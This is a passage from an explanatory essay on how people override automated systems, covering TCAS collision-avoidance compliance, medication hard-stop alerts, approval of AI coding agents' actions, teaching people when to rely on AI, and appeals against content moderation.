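*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated the figures of 38% and 34%. But the 34%, the share of "opposite" responses, probably misrepresents what pilots did. About nine in ten of these responses were to level-off advisories, which typically come when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot who is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and responds exactly as TCAS assumes will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, so Method A does not count the advisory as followed. The researchers examined the "opposite" cases and found that most were late responses. They think Method A may overcount opposite responses, but say that only data recorded on board could confirm this.

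The evidence that crews respond poorly to "climb" and "descend" advisories is stronger. Even under Method B, crews followed only 31% of these 270 advisories and made no detectable response to 23%. More time did not seem to help. Crews were following 26% of the advisories still active after 12 seconds, although advisories that crews obeyed promptly may have ended before then.

The override rate depends on what counts as an override, as it did with the medication alerts in Seoul. Under Method B, the rate is about 10% if only opposite responses and failures to respond count, and 45% if every incorrect response counts.

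Radar can only roughly measure responses over eight seconds. It updates every four seconds, so researchers cannot tell exactly when an advisory began, and the software that smooths the tracks can distort altitude and vertical speed. The study also did not examine why crews failed to follow advisories.

It also cannot show how much harm the failures did. For aircraft that came within one nautical mile and 1,000 feet of each other after a "climb" or "descend" advisory, the average vertical gap was about 450 feet when crews followed the advisory and 230 feet when they flew the opposite way, by Method A. But these averages come from only five and ten cases, respectively.

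Londner and Moss studied a much larger sample: 80,955 encounters near big US airports in which TCAS first advised a climb or descent. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much easier test than the European one. Crews met it in 56% of cases.

### Why crews do not respond

Resolution advisories are too rare for pilots to learn from experience. The European recordings contain 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years.

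An advisory may also contradict what the pilot is doing. Londner and Moss found that, excluding approaches to parallel runways, crews responded to 47% of advisories that reversed the aircraft's vertical direction. Their figures imply a rate of about 68% for the other advisories. According to the FAA bulletin, crews may also hesitate because they have a controller's clearance or fear scrutiny afterwards.

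Visual contact probably explains some of the American results, but it can't fully explain why crews don't follow advisories. Pilots approaching parallel runways can often see the aircraft beside them, and a climb would mean abandoning the landing. When an advisory on such an approach required the aircraft to reverse its vertical direction, only 7% of crews responded. Pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft at high altitude, yet Michalski and Drozdowski found that, by Method A, crews above 29,000 feet correctly followed only 4 of 28 "climb" advisories.

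Some advisories were badly worded. An earlier version of TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when it required a pilot to reduce vertical speed, and some crews increased it. The current version announces "level off, level off". Pilots can misunderstand this too, and the FAA stresses that they must level off promptly rather than wait for the next flight level.

Many of the overrides in these studies may have been harmless, since many advisories occur when the aircraft are already safely apart. But when Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, their model predicted lower response rates where a collision was more likely, so using the same average rate for every encounter underestimated the risk. The model was trained mostly on safe encounters, though, and crews in real danger may respond more often than it predicts.

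Exact criteria for abandoning a landing are not enough to make crews comply. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation recommends that an approach be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear conditions. The aircraft must be on the correct path and ready to land, flying no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed and descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Pilots can read most of these values from their instruments. If the approach does not meet the criteria, the crew should abandon the landing and go around. In a 2017 report on go-arounds, the Foundation said that crews did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so crews may learn from experience that ignoring the rule is safe.

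### Practice, feedback and automation

A short list of exceptions settles in advance whether TCAS or the controller has priority, so a crew doesn't have to debate it with half a minute left. Pilots still need to practise recognising an advisory and flying the manoeuvre when startled, preferably in a simulator and with a controller giving the opposite instruction. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA expects airlines to have crews practise several types of advisory, including some that require no change in vertical speed.

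Because advisories are rare, pilots also need feedback on the few they receive. Michalski and Drozdowski recommend that operators monitor how crews respond and tell them how they did. Onboard recordings can distinguish late responses from wrong ones better than radar can. Airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-jet crews 40%, as measured by Method B. Training might account for some of the gap, but the two groups also received different mixes of advisories.

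Reducing unnecessary advisories should help too. IFALPA and IFATCA advise pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. Airbus offers a function that reduces advisories in congested airspace. A newer system, ACAS Xa, estimates the risk of collision and filters out many advisories when that risk is low. The FAA says ACAS Xa issues fewer advisories than TCAS while protecting aircraft equally well.

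ACAS Xo, an optional addition to ACAS Xa, lets pilots apply the visual exception before an alarm, when they can identify the other aircraft calmly. During certain visual approaches, a crew that can see a nearby aircraft may designate it, and the system then suppresses advisories about that aircraft while still protecting against all others. The designation ends automatically if the two aircraft move more than six nautical miles apart.

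Some Airbus aircraft can also fly the manoeuvre automatically. The autopilot flies at the vertical speed that TCAS requires, and the pilot leaves it connected and watches. If it does not keep to that speed, the pilot must disconnect it and fly by hand. A pilot who freezes therefore complies with the advisory instead of overriding it, as would happen on other aircraft. In the European study, the autopilot might have followed many of the 23% of "climb" and "descend" advisories that got no response. The study did not compare aircraft with and without the function, so it cannot show how well the automation works. The pilot also has to notice if the autopilot makes a mistake, which is again Bainbridge's problem of people monitoring a machine that does the job better than they do.

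Automation doesn't help when a crew or a fault has disabled the advisories. In a separate two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. They think most of these crews selected it by mistake. On another 1.4% of flights, TCAS was not working. An override rate calculated from resolution advisories leaves out these flights.

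### Applying the lessons to learned systems

TCAS is rule-based automation with thresholds set by engineers, and it does not learn from data. Engineers can test the same logic in millions of simulated encounters before pilots rely on it, and pilots can practise with the advisories they will receive in flight. This testing and practice help justify a rule that leaves so little room for judgment.

A learned system that recommends treatments or bail decisions may fail on cases unlike its training data, and an update can change which cases it gets wrong. Its users may also have more time than a pilot does, and better information that the system lacks. An institution would need strong evidence of reliability before requiring staff to follow such a system almost always, and mistaken overrides would have to be far more harmful than mistaken compliance, as they are in collision avoidance.

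The need to rank conflicting instructions does carry over from aviation to other fields. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends stopping a drug while a senior doctor on the phone orders the nurse to continue it. The hospital should decide beforehand which instruction the nurse must follow, tell the doctor about the rule, and have both of them practise it.

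## Designing the step by which a person overrides

Once an institution has decided when staff should override a system, it has to decide what they must do to override it. Staff might click a button, type a reason, phone a pharmacist or wait for a supervisor. In one hospital trial, a more demanding step made prescribers about four times as likely to drop a risky order, but four patients then waited too long for drugs they needed.

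### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An institution can have staff record their own decision before the system shows its recommendation. This guards against automation bias, because the recommendation cannot influence a judgment already recorded. The record also shows what staff would have decided alone, so the institution can later compare their accuracy with the system's.

The drawback is that people may cling to their first answer. This may have happened in four of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, where clinicians judged each case first and then kept their own answer too often. Those studies do not show that the order caused the mistake, because the clinicians could have been overconfident without giving a first answer. Deciding twice also takes too long for a pilot who has five seconds to act.

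A first answer also gives people something to average with the recommendation. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this habit naïve advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products, and the manager always averages its forecast with her own. She knows nothing special about the first product but guesses 130, so she settles on 115, although 100 was the better estimate. For the second product, she knows that a festival next door will add 40 sales, so she forecasts 140 but settles on 120, which includes only half of the extra sales. She should have ignored her own guess for the first product and added the full 40 for the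 second, which she can't do if she gives her forecast the same weight every time.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions to consult. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight each time, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, without revealing how it worked, and this reduced the error by 25%. In a third, they discouraged participants from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and had them depart from it only because of information that only they had, which reduced the error by 34%. The effect may differ for an advisor choosing a category, who cannot move halfway towards a recommendation.

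*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar change for when the algorithm makes the final forecast. Instead of asking people for their own forecast, the institution asks how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it does not use. The shop manager would answer zero for the first product and 40 for the second. In a simplified mathematical model, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for people's own forecasts, because those forecasts contain random error.

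These results suggest asking staff a narrower question before they see a recommendation. The job office could show its advisors the algorithm's inputs and ask what else they know about the job seeker. An advisor would then write down that the woman spent the gap in her work history nursing her father, without choosing a category that the advisor might feel obliged to defend. The experiments did not test this exact sequence, so the office would have to test it.

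Another option is to decide case by case whether a person sees the AI's advice, or sees the case at all. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people checking facts gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In their study, the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and pass the others to people with its prediction, though showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation. An institution that adopts this policy still needs people to check a random sample of the automated cases, as Tan and colleagues recommend.

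### How much effort an override takes

Making overrides laborious discourages people from overriding on a slight doubt, but it also prevents some good overrides, because the effort adds to the cost c in the threshold formula. For example, a doctor might have to make a phone call to override the hospital tool that recommends sending a patient home. If she dislikes the call as much as a loss of 4, then with the losses assumed earlier she will override only if she is more than 50% sure that the tool is wrong, although the patient's interests justify an override once the chance of that is one in six.

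Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomized trial in August 2006 of a new alert that was laborious to override. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the alert or usual practice. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a strict rule.

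A hard stop blocks a person from proceeding against the system without an extra step. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the Pennsylvania version worked. When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could proceed by entering one particular reason for the antibiotic, preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. Under the usual practice, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the pharmacist intervened by phoning the clinician.

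A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the hard stop was so clearly going to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm. After about six months, the researchers had found four patients in the hard-stop group whose treatment was late, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and the trial ended early. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The hospitals abandoned the hard stop and kept the pharmacist's calls.

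The rule had no exception for patients who needed both drugs immediately. Becker's Hospital Review's *UPenn Study* reports that this was the situation in all four cases. The one listed exception covered preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia but, read literally, not treating it. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The phone call was meant to cover every unlisted case, but it added a delay even when the patient could not wait. The hospitals could have let clinicians proceed at once by declaring an urgent need for both drugs, then had the system order a blood-clotting test automatically and a pharmacist review the case the same day.

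The 57.2% figure measures compliance with the alert, so a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success. If the hard-stop group had responded at the control group's rate, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the hard stop changed the response to about 85 alerts, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the hard stop was worth those delays depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, which the response rates do not measure.

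Some effort is useful because it makes people look at a fact that may be wrong. At an emergency department in the Bronx, an alert had clinicians enter the patient's initials and year of birth before placing an order. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that near-miss orders for the wrong patient fell by 35% during an eight-week pilot. The study compared the pilot only with the period before the alert, so something else may have contributed. Still, typing the initials takes a few seconds. A clinic with a kidney-dose rule could similarly ask prescribers to type the latest clearance reading instead of clicking "I understand".

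### Approving the actions of coding agents

Even a small step loses its value if people have to repeat it all day. AI coding agents write software and run commands for developers, and many ask for permission before they act. Each request is a recommendation, and a developer who refuses it overrides the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent reject 3% of these requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans probably get more attention because they come less often, and because developers know what they want the software to do and the agent may not.

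A rejection rate of 3% could be about right if nearly all commands are safe. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real developer. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which it began making the default in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but this figure does not measure how often it blocks harmless ones. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant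 requests for approval do not keep people safe, but notes that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

In records of real use, developers correct an agent afterwards more often than they stop it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code after 3.5% to 5.2% of prompts but asked for corrections after about 46%. Experience seems to change how people supervise. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

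Correcting the agent afterwards works for a badly written function but not for a deleted database. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The researchers also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, and more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or actions that developers could undo. An institution could require staff to approve in advance only the actions that nobody can reverse, and let them undo the rest later.

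### Giving a reason

Requiring a reason may make people think before they override, and the reasons they give can show an institution where its system goes wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined how well reasons reveal such faults in six intensive care units at a large American hospital. Prescribers who overrode a medication alert could leave out the reason or choose one of six from a menu, including "inaccurate warning", "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before".

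Between June and November 2016, prescribers overrode 26,501 alerts and chose "inaccurate warning" for 268 of them, or 1%. Two reviewers used criteria set in advance to judge the 93 of these 268 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions.

| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
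| All | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The researchers used the override reasons to find specific faults that the hospital could fix. For example, an allergy record for heparin set off an alert for potassium chloride because the software had matched the saline in both products. In another case, someone had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone.

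The reason a person gives for an override may be false. All 15 interaction alerts were accurate and warned of possible harm, most often a heart rhythm disturbance. Prescribers may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made the combination safe, but that is different from saying the alert was wrong. The software did not let them add a comment once they had chosen a reason, so the records don't show what they meant.

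Counting how often people choose a reason also gives a poor estimate of how often the system is wrong. Only 22 of the 493 prescribers who overrode alerts ever chose "inaccurate warning". The options also overlapped. Of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, 30 were appropriate because the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the menu had a separate option for that. A hospital that searched its records for only one of these two reasons would miss many faults of the same kind.

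A menu of override reasons would help more if it listed checkable facts rather than verdicts. A reviewer can confirm "has taken this drug since the reaction" but must guess what the prescriber meant by "inaccurate warning" or "benefit outweighs risk." A line of free text is useful for facts the menu omits. For example, federal probation officers' written justifications revealed their double-counting.

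The hospital should also make it easy to act on the reason given for an override. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records, so the same alerts would presumably appear again for the other patients. The hospital's previous software made this easier by offering to remove an allergy from the record as soon as a prescriber gave the reason that the patient did not have it.

### Asking a second person

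A second person who must approve an override may notice a mistake or know something that the first does not. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, counts an alert as a hard stop if the user can proceed only when a third party overrides it. Requiring a second person's approval prevents some bad overrides and some good ones, so its value depends on how well staff already override.

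In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the system alone is right 900 times. Suppose Offices A and C each appoint a supervisor who refuses 60% of the wrong overrides and 20% of the right ones.

| | Office A | Office C |
|---|---|---|
| Right overrides, before and after refusals | 80 → 64 | 95 → 76 |
| Wrong overrides, before and after refusals | 20 → 8 | 155 → 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 960 → 956 | 840 → 914 |

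The supervisor's approval helps a lot at Office C, where staff override too readily, but does slight harm at Office A, where they override well. Neither effect includes the supervisor's time or the delay. An office should therefore estimate how accurate its overrides are before it adds a second approval.

Supervisors in the US federal probation system had to approve every override, and the overrides still made the risk levels less accurate. The records do not show how many worse overrides the supervisors refused. But a supervisor who follows the same policy and reads the same file as the officer is likely to make the same mistakes.

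Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how little a second check can add. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People might do better as second reviewers if they saw only a few doubtful commands, instead of one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

A second opinion is worth more if the second person judges the case before learning what the first decided. The EU AI Act's requirement that two people separately verify a biometric match is closer to this than having a supervisor sign a finished form.

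The institution must also choose which decisions need the signature. If only overrides need one, staff have a reason to follow the system whenever they are in doubt. This is reasonable when the system recommends admitting a patient, which is usually safe, but not when it recommends sending home a patient with a known warning sign. In that case, the hospital could let the doctor keep the patient in on her own authority but require a colleague's agreement to discharge. Whichever decisions need a signature, the warfarin trial is a reason to let staff act first and get approval afterwards when a delay could be dangerous.

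### Teaching people when to rely on the system

Staff can also learn where a system tends to fail by studying examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with online workers who answered questions about passages of text with an AI's help. The workers practised on selected examples, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson from each. About half worked out where the AI made its errors, and their performance improved.

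Because so many workers drew the wrong lessons, a later team wrote the lessons itself. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people did a task alone and when they relied on the AI. Their software then represented each case as a list of numbers, with similar cases close together, and searched for clusters in which people's habits led to errors. For each cluster it chose one instruction, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The search favoured clusters in which the same instruction was right for most cases, and avoided very small or very large ones.

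A language model then described each cluster in words, using 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The software searched for cases outside the cluster that matched the description and cases inside that did not, and the language model revised the description to account for them. One description began as a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After the software found a busy city street that resembled it, the description became a clear and uncongested highway at night.

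Participants first read a card about the AI's accuracy on different kinds of cases. In a lesson on each cluster, they then answered one example, learned whether they and the AI were right, read the rule and looked through similar cases. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The researchers tested the method on spotting traffic lights in blurred road images and on multiple-choice questions from various school and university subjects.

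| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with the rule also on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, rule on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain over people who used the AI without lessons. Participants also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. The written rules may not explain the whole gain, though. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method, with feedback but no rules, and reached 80.4% accuracy. The 2.2-point gap between the two trained groups could be due to chance.

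The lessons made no difference on the questions. The AI was already 20 points more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which gave them some guidance on when to doubt it. Accuracy was about five points lower when the rule appeared on screen without lessons, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A drafter should therefore not assume that putting an override criterion next to each recommendation will help, as staff may need to practise with it first.

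Both experiments used AI systems that are now obsolete, including GPT-3.5, which supplied the answers to the questions. In newer work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants did better after learning only which facts the algorithm used. Such information may also stay correct longer than a rule about where a model fails, because it holds until the inputs change.

General warnings about risk are unlikely to be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who did not. This knowledge may not be what makes them less careful, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Institutions should still test their training by planting known errors among real recommendations, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting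 how many of them staff catch.

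## Overriding after the fact: appeals against content moderation

Social media platforms often let software remove posts before a person reviews them, so a person can override the software only afterwards, usually when the user appeals. In a case from January 2021, Meta's software had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because it misclassified the images as forbidden nudity. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), the company restored the post after the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, selected the case. An appeal gives the reviewer far more time than a pilot or a prescriber has, but it can correct only the mistakes that somebody contests.

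### Three ways to appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, gives users rights of appeal. The text published by the Council of the EU requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user which rule it applied and why, whether it used automated means, and how to contest the decision.

Article 20 requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system, open to users for at least six months after they learn of a moderation decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds for thinking the decision wrong. This is a "must override" criterion, though "sufficient grounds" is a standard rather than a rule. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated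 means".

A person may not have to read every complaint. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a site about constitutional law, argues that the wording leaves room for staff to supervise the system at a higher level. On that reading, software could decide most complaints about decisions made by other software, and some reversals would not be human overrides. In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board went further and asked Meta to let users appeal automated decisions to a person in certain cases.

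Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. They charge users little or nothing and normally have 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, and the user can still go to court. Articles 20 and 21 exempt small companies unless they run a very large platform.

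Meta's users have a third route, the Oversight Board, which selects a few cases from around the world. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. It can also recommend rule changes, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt.

### How often reviewers reverse decisions

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That total does not separate decisions made by software from those made by human moderators. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so a platform reviewing an appeal is mostly interpreting rules it wrote.

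The outside bodies' results need more care, because many of their decisions involve no judgment about the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Ireland, asks the platform for the content in dispute. If the content does not arrive within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives these totals:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
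|---|---|---|
| Reversed after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The reversal rate is 88% if it includes default decisions, which the Centre makes for the user when a platform fails to supply the content. The platform's original decision may have been right in those cases. In the 2,907 cases where the Centre saw the content, it reversed 59% of the platforms' decisions.

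The 59% depends in turn on which cases the Centre was able to review:

| What the user contested | Eligible disputes | Reviewed on the merits | Reversed on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave a post up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |

When a platform does not send the Centre a post that it left up, the Centre can often view it through the user's link, but it can't do that with a suspended account. If the platforms had supplied the content for another 5,000 suspensions and the Centre had reversed 35% of them, the overall reversal rate would have been about 44% instead of 59%, even though the platforms' original decisions would have been the same.

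Another certified body, User Rights in Berlin, shows a similar gap. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, compared with 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is useful, though they also publish figures on how often platforms ignore it.

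### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Even a rate based only on the merits does not measure how often a platform is wrong, because people do not appeal at random. Suppose a platform removes one million posts and 2.4% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal half of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones, and a perfect reviewer decides every appeal.

| | Wrong removals | Right removals | Total |
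|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 24,000 | 976,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed | 12,000 | 19,520 | 31,520 |
| Reversed | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

The reviewer reverses 12,000 of 31,520 appeals, or 38%, which is about 16 times the error rate among all removals. An appeal works like the warning signs in the threshold calculation. It is 25 times as common among wrong removals as among right ones, so it multiplies the odds that a removal was wrong by 25.

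The reversal rate can also change while the platform's accuracy stays the same. If appealing becomes easier and 5% of the users with rightly removed posts try it, the rate drops to 20%. If the reviewer mistakenly upholds a fifth of the wrong removals that reach appeal and reverses 5% of the right ones, the original 38% becomes 34%. A platform could also reduce the rate to zero by rejecting every appeal.

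It is also hard to infer the error rate from the reversal rate. A perfect reviewer would reverse 30% of appealed decisions if 9% of all decisions were wrong and the people affected by those were about four times as likely to appeal as everyone else. The reviewer would also reverse 30% if only 1% were wrong and those people were 42 times as likely to appeal. The Commission's figure is consistent with both possibilities.

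A random sample of all removals can show how often they are mistaken. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it has acted against, has people label whether each one broke its rules, and calculates the share that did. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about 9% of these actions on Facebook were mistakes. With that error rate and the appeal habits in the example, a perfect reviewer would reverse 71% of appeals.

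Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. In the same quarter, about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of everything people posted and the second is a share of what Meta removed. The second is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a removal.

Precision also has weaknesses. Meta chooses the labellers, and they apply Meta's rules, so a removal under a bad rule counts as correct. A wrongful removal also counts as correct if the labellers misread an exception in the same way as the original moderators. A half-yearly average can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A sudden rise in appeals might reveal such a bug sooner than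 the average would.

### The test a reviewer applies

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform's decision was consistent with its own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. The Oversight Board does the same, then applies a three-part test from international human rights law. The rule must be clear and accessible, it must serve a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, which means using the least intrusive measure that would work. The first part tests the wording of the rule, so the Board can fault a criterion as well as the person or software that applied it.

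In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board pointed out that the nudity policy expressly allowed uncovered female nipples for "breast cancer awareness". The post fell within that exception, but the software had failed to apply it. Rewriting the exception would not have helped, so the Board recommended better detection of text laid over images, which Meta introduced in July 2021. Meta says that in one 30-day period in 2023, it sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so the figure does not measure how many mistakes were avoided.

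A case from Brazil shows a fault in the rule. In December 2025 a self-described journalist posted an 18-second video on Instagram of a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes. The caption gave the bus route and expressed concern about women's safety. Human reviewers removed the video under a ban on "creepshots", secretly taken images that focus on sexualised parts of the body. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) overturned the removal.

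The public rule bans such images when the user posting them intends to mock, sexualise or identify the person shown, and the policy also recognises that survivors need to share their experiences. Meta's internal guidance on videos of public masturbation tells reviewers to remove any that mock, sexualise or identify the person, even if the post condemns the act. The Board concluded that reviewers following this guidance had to remove the video. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that the post did not try to identify the man, but users and reviewers were clearly working from different texts.

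Meta also had no prescribed alternative to removal in the Brazilian case. When it restored the video, it added a warning screen, which it acknowledged was "outside the letter of the policy". The screen automatically stopped Instagram from recommending the video. The Board accepted the warning but objected to the loss of recommendations, which kept a post meant to raise awareness from reaching the public.

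The Board decided a similar Indian case at the same time, but the source of the error is less clear. A news organisation had posted a video of a woman confronting a man who was groping her on a bus. Meta's rules allow such footage if the post raises awareness without an "entertainment or sensational context", the victim is not identifiable and there is no nudity. The Board found that the video met all three conditions. Yet reviewers had assessed it three times and policy specialists once, and none of them applied the exception. Ordinary reviewers could not have applied it, because Meta reserves it for specialists. Neither Meta's public rules nor its internal guidance defines "sensational context", which may be why several reviewers agreed on the wrong answer.

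### Turning reasons into better rules

The exception in the Indian case came from an earlier appeal. In 2022 the Board considered a video of a group of men sexually assaulting a woman in India. According to Meta's *Allowing More Social Discourse on Sexual Harassment* (2025), the Board recommended an exception for posts that raise awareness without exposing the victim. The Brazilian video later showed that the new exception was too narrow, because it covered only unwanted touching. In August 2026 the Board recommended extending it to other forms of sexual violence and aligning the internal guidance with the public rule.

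For each recommendation, the Board also states what would count as carrying it out, such as an updated public policy or a copy of the new internal guidance. Someone drafting override criteria could do the same, since a vague promise to "review the wording" is hard to check.

A reviewer's reasons can help improve a rule even when the reviewer upholds the decision. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a 2026 case about a Russian activist who tore up his passport at a press event. The Board upheld Meta's decision but said Meta's privacy rules needed an exception. The case would count only as a success for the existing rule if measured by reversal rate.

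Meta appears to act on many of the Board's recommendations, though the published figures are generous because they also count recommendations it has not fully carried out. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts "implementation or progress" on 74% of more than 300 recommendations, and the Board requires proof from Meta before it counts one as implemented. Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025. A policy change does not prove that moderators make fewer mistakes, as the Indian case shows.

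Outside bodies have less influence over individual decisions. User Rights tracks how often platforms end up treating content as it recommended, including cases in which it agreed with the platform. Eder and colleagues report that this rate is almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Appeals Centre Europe often isn't told whether platforms carried out its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech that had been left up, and knows of only a handful that were carried out. A user can therefore win an appeal and see no change, which matters when a platform or regulator cites the right of appeal as a safeguard.

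### What appeals add and whom they miss

The person affected by a decision often has information that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. An appeal gives that person a chance to supply it. User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and platforms reversed their decisions at that stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The explanation may have persuaded them, or they may have found it easier to give way than to defend the decision. A job office could do the same by sending job seekers their category and the reason for it, and inviting a reply.

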